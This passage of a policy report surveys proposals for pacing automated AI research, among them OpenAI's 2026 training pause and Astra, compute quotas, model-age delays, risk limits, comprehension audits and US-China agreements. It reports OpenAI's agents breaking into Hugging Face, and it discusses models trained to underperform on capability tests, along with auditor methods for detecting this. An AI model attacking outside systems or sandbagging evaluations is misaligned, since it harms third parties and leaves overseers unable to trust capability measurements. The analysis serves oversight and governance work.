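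The argument is persuasive because a pause by one company would do little to slow an industry-wide race. But if every company restrains itself only if the others do, none of them has to go first. Anthropic also acknowledges that when it withdrew the promise, the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and reckless ones continue, had not yet arisen. A company can withdraw any limit that it alone enforces.

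### OpenAI's pause

The effect of a threshold depends heavily on who interprets it, as OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 show. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, outside experts asked whether the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had been treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High, the level below. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that "if this doesn't cross the line into Critical," OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system. Outsiders could not settle the question from the published wording.

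On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, identified the model as Astra. It cited the Hugging Face attack and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training.

The same day, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The paused training, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts, was meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for deployment. The company's later post *Path to Astra* says that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, with tighter restrictions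 on Astra's cyber abilities.

The pause restricted one kind of training but did not stop research, since existing models could still write code and propose ideas. A danger from cyberattacks triggered the pause. Research speed played a smaller part, as OpenAI said only that its "rapid progress" added urgency.

OpenAI chose the pause's trigger, scope and end date. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover the pause. A data-centre operator could have confirmed that a large job had stopped, but could not easily have shown that OpenAI had not moved the work elsewhere.

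### The call for pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not ask for an immediate halt. Two months later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised embedded evaluators at Anthropic. He also called for coordination among companies and global cooperation, which depend on other companies and governments.

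A report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examines the letter's reasoning. It finds evidence that companies are moving toward full automation, but less evidence about how much this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. For example, Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a recent speed-up, but Epoch AI's independent tests had shown none as of August. The institute still favours preparing now, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

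"Pacing" can mean almost any kind of restraint, so the choice of rule matters more than agreement on the word.

### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how far capabilities can increase within a given period. For example, a limit of 9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index would allow about as much progress as a fourfold increase in training compute. A company that reached the limit early would have to wait for the next period before improving its best model again.

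This rule restricts the output of research and lets the company choose the inputs, so the regulator would not need to know whether compute, labour or data was limiting progress. But a company could cut the cost of running a model a hundredfold and run a hundred times as many AI researchers without changing the model's score. It could also save up improvements and combine them on the first day of the next period, or train a model to underperform on the tests.

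The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests ways to detect deliberate underperformance. Auditors could train the model further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and other AI systems could review the company's work for signs that the company had trained the model to hide that ability.

### A delay before new models do research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also proposes that companies use only older models for AI research. Its best guess is that a model should have finished training at least nine months before it can conduct or assist with such work. The rule would restrict the quality of AI labour, but not human research or the amount of compute used for experiments.

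A delay matters most when the feedback loop is fast. In Burtsev's example, where an improvement's effect grows by at most half in each cycle, adding nine months to every cycle would change the maximum growth as follows:

| Cycle without the rule | Time for the effect to double | Time to double with a nine-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 months | 17 months |
| 3 months | 5 months | 21 months |
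| 6 months | 10 months | 26 months |

The rule slows the fastest case by a factor of ten and the slowest by only two and a half. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that research will accelerate sharply can accept a rule that would be a small burden if they are right. The delay would also give people time to study a model before it could influence its successor. Companies might release new models to the public before using them for research, the opposite of what they do now.

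Companies would look for ways around the date. They could improve an old model with better prompts and scaffolding, or run far more copies of it. They might claim that further training does not make an old model new. An employee could ask the public version of a new model for research ideas. The project wants auditors to examine what the models do and decide whether it counts as AI research. It thinks this would be feasible after some trial and error. It would allow exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research only if these did not become loopholes.

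### Moving compute out of capabilities research

Another option in the AI Futures plan is to restrict how companies use their compute. Once AI systems can fully automate software engineering, a company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to run models for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. It could use the remaining 5 per cent to improve capabilities. Requiring 100 per cent for outside customers would amount to a pause, since no compute would be left for training.

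Suppose a company uses half of its compute to improve capabilities. The rule would cut that to a tenth of its present level, or effectively to a fifth if safety research helped capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of the compute would. It would reduce the compute for running AI researchers and the compute for experiments together, so the regulator would not have to know which was scarcer. This is an important advantage over a cap on only one of these uses.

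Better software would gradually undo the restriction. If small experiments remain informative, a fivefold gain in efficiency would let the company do as much research on a fifth of the chips. A simple calculation suggests that this gain would take more than two years at the reduced pace, starting from today's fastest estimates of software progress and assuming that improvements get no harder to find. The AI Futures Project itself objects that a fixed percentage would gain the most time while models are still fairly weak, even though time would be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and could help more with safety research.

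A company could try to satisfy the rule by selling computing services to a partner that generates training data and sends it back. The project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' use of their models. It expects auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations.

Safety research needs a different check, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The project would require companies to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used its safety compute for capabilities would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its rivals. But the company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, making the experiments less useful. The project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of perhaps 5 per cent for safety and adjusting the rules before raising it.

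The Institute for Progress also wants to redirect compute and skilled staff, but only after research crosses a threshold for severe risk. Both would go to safety research, society's defences, or wider use of existing AI. The institute leaves the thresholds and incentives to be worked out later. It recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation draft guidelines with companies and outside experts, including plans for moving resources while keeping the companies commercially viable.

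Progress under this version of pacing could still be much faster than it is today. The plan is easier for sceptics to accept because no one has to act until the threshold is crossed, but this also makes it vulnerable to delay. If automated research can accelerate within months, a government that waits for clear evidence may start negotiating incentives after the fastest period of progress has begun. Companies could also relabel the restricted research as safety work or product development.

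### A limit on risk

The AI Futures Project's ideal rule would limit danger directly. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit. It could do this by slowing down or by using safer methods, such as models whose reasoning people can read.

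In the project's example, three companies are each limited to a risk of about 1 per cent a month, which would bring the total risk to about 40 per cent after 17 months. The project calls this limit "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It proposes the limit because it thinks unrestricted development would be more dangerous, with a risk of 75 per cent in the same example.

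No assessor has a record of predicting such events, so a difference between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent would mean little, yet under this rule it could decide whether a company had to stop. Companies would press for lower estimates, and a hostile government could choose assessors who gave higher ones. Compute is a worse measure of danger, but an auditor can check compliance with a compute quota against records.

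### Requiring people to understand the work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a limit based on human understanding. An auditor would choose a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. Those people could use AI to find and display files but not to answer the questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them would have to give an adequate explanation. Nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since researchers often do not know.

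After a failed audit, the team would stop work on that contribution, and hold any release that depends on it, until staff showed they understood the contribution. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything. The audits would deliberately make human review a constraint on the work.

Auditors would not have to examine everything. If a fraction *f* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

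1 − (1−f)^n

If the failure rate is 25 per cent, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, but at a rate of 5 per cent it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. A small audit programme could therefore detect that understanding was breaking down across a company, but it could easily miss one dangerous change.

Bodkin and colleagues also measured how people review code in public AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters to June 2026, covering 224 organizations and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. The typical regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code by the end. The share of changes that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent for changes with no detected AI use. For accounts that submit changes in very large numbers, often automatically, that share fell from about half to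 below 30 per cent. The decline was smaller among projects active throughout.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for code with signs of AI use, and 46 per cent for other code. This suggests that reviewers' attention did not keep pace with the amount of code, but not that they did less in total, because each contributor submitted nearly three times as much. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, and public projects may differ from the leading laboratories. But Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he now barely looks at raw code.

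Staff could cram before an audit, and a company could send whoever explains the work best instead of the person who approved it. The short notice and the auditor's power to require particular people are meant to prevent this. Deciding how much work one person can answer for is a harder problem. If a company treats the output of a thousand agents as a single contribution, someone may explain its design well and still miss a harmful detail. Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a frontier laboratory, and Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot without binding penalties.

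### International limits

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario, called Plan A, in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. It offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the countries first declare their compute and pause all new training, then negotiate the terms on which training resumes.

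*What Plan A Cannot Verify* describes two of Plan A's restrictions: rival powers install devices in each other's data centres to enforce training pauses, and a rule makes research public. *Plan A by AI 2040* reports that countries also limit growth in robots and compute to fourfold a year. This limit is higher than the 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so the plan would slow the use of chips for AI development much more than their accumulation.

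Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this accumulation could make a broken agreement more dangerous than no agreement. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, a year-long explosion would shrink to about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that left the agreement could also use all the algorithms the others had agreed not to use.

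The exact figures assume that compute keeps helping at the same rate and that nothing else takes time. If experiments or training runs had a minimum length, an explosion in a day would be impossible. Still, the objection is right that pausing research while adding chips has a real drawback. Plan A addresses this by placing each side's newest computers where the other side could destroy them if the agreement collapsed. That would discourage cheating, but it would also make a false accusation very dangerous.

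Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoid much of this build-up in their draft treaty, which aims to stop development before superintelligence. It restricts training compute, dangerous research and unmonitored groups of chips together. To evade it, a country would need hidden chips and researchers willing to keep a secret. The treaty would also have to last, because existing ideas would remain and computers could still improve. The AI Futures Project rejects a permanent halt because it expects the halt to collapse eventually and to give secret projects more time.

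### Delayed benefits and abuse of power

Any rule that slows AI research may also delay its benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies forward by years or decades. Delaying an effective treatment by a year harms everyone who would have received it in that year, so a pause needs a stronger justification than general unease about speed.

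Different rules would have different drawbacks. A ban on data centres would take computing power from hospitals and businesses as well as AI laboratories. A rule that moves chips from research to serving customers would make existing AI cheaper and more available but delay better models. The Institute for Progress favours this kind of trade-off and wants any early measure to be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be less dangerous than feared. Better measurement and cybersecurity meet that test more easily than a long pause.

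Pacing rules, like chip controls, could also let a government favour one company. Favouritism would be harder to hide if every company had to reserve the same percentage of its compute for customers. But even equal percentages favour companies with more chips, since 5 per cent of a large stock allows more research than 5 per cent of a small one. The institute warns against concentrating power in a few companies and against rules that systematically disadvantage the more cautious ones.

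### Competition with China

The most common strategic objection is that American restrictions would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers learn from American algorithms and train their models on the outputs of American models, so a halt in the United States would slow them too. If these estimates are right, the United States could pause temporarily without losing its lead, but not indefinitely.

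Under the nine-month delay on new models, Chinese researchers could use better AI assistants than American researchers could if China's best models are only four to eight months behind. The United States could end the rule if China came too close, provided it could measure the gap. But Chinese companies may also keep their strongest models private, and an automated laboratory could close a gap of a few months quickly.

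Racing ahead is also risky if a rival can steal the result. The AI Futures Project doubts that American laboratories could protect their models from a determined government. If they can't, time spent on security might preserve more of their lead than time spent on better models. This argument supports a delay only if companies use it to improve their security, so a pacing rule would need to require that.

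On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. Neither limits research, but the Institute for Progress proposes using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification. Companies can already face legal penalties for breaking domestic rules, but an agreement between rival governments would need verification that current technology cannot yet fully provide.
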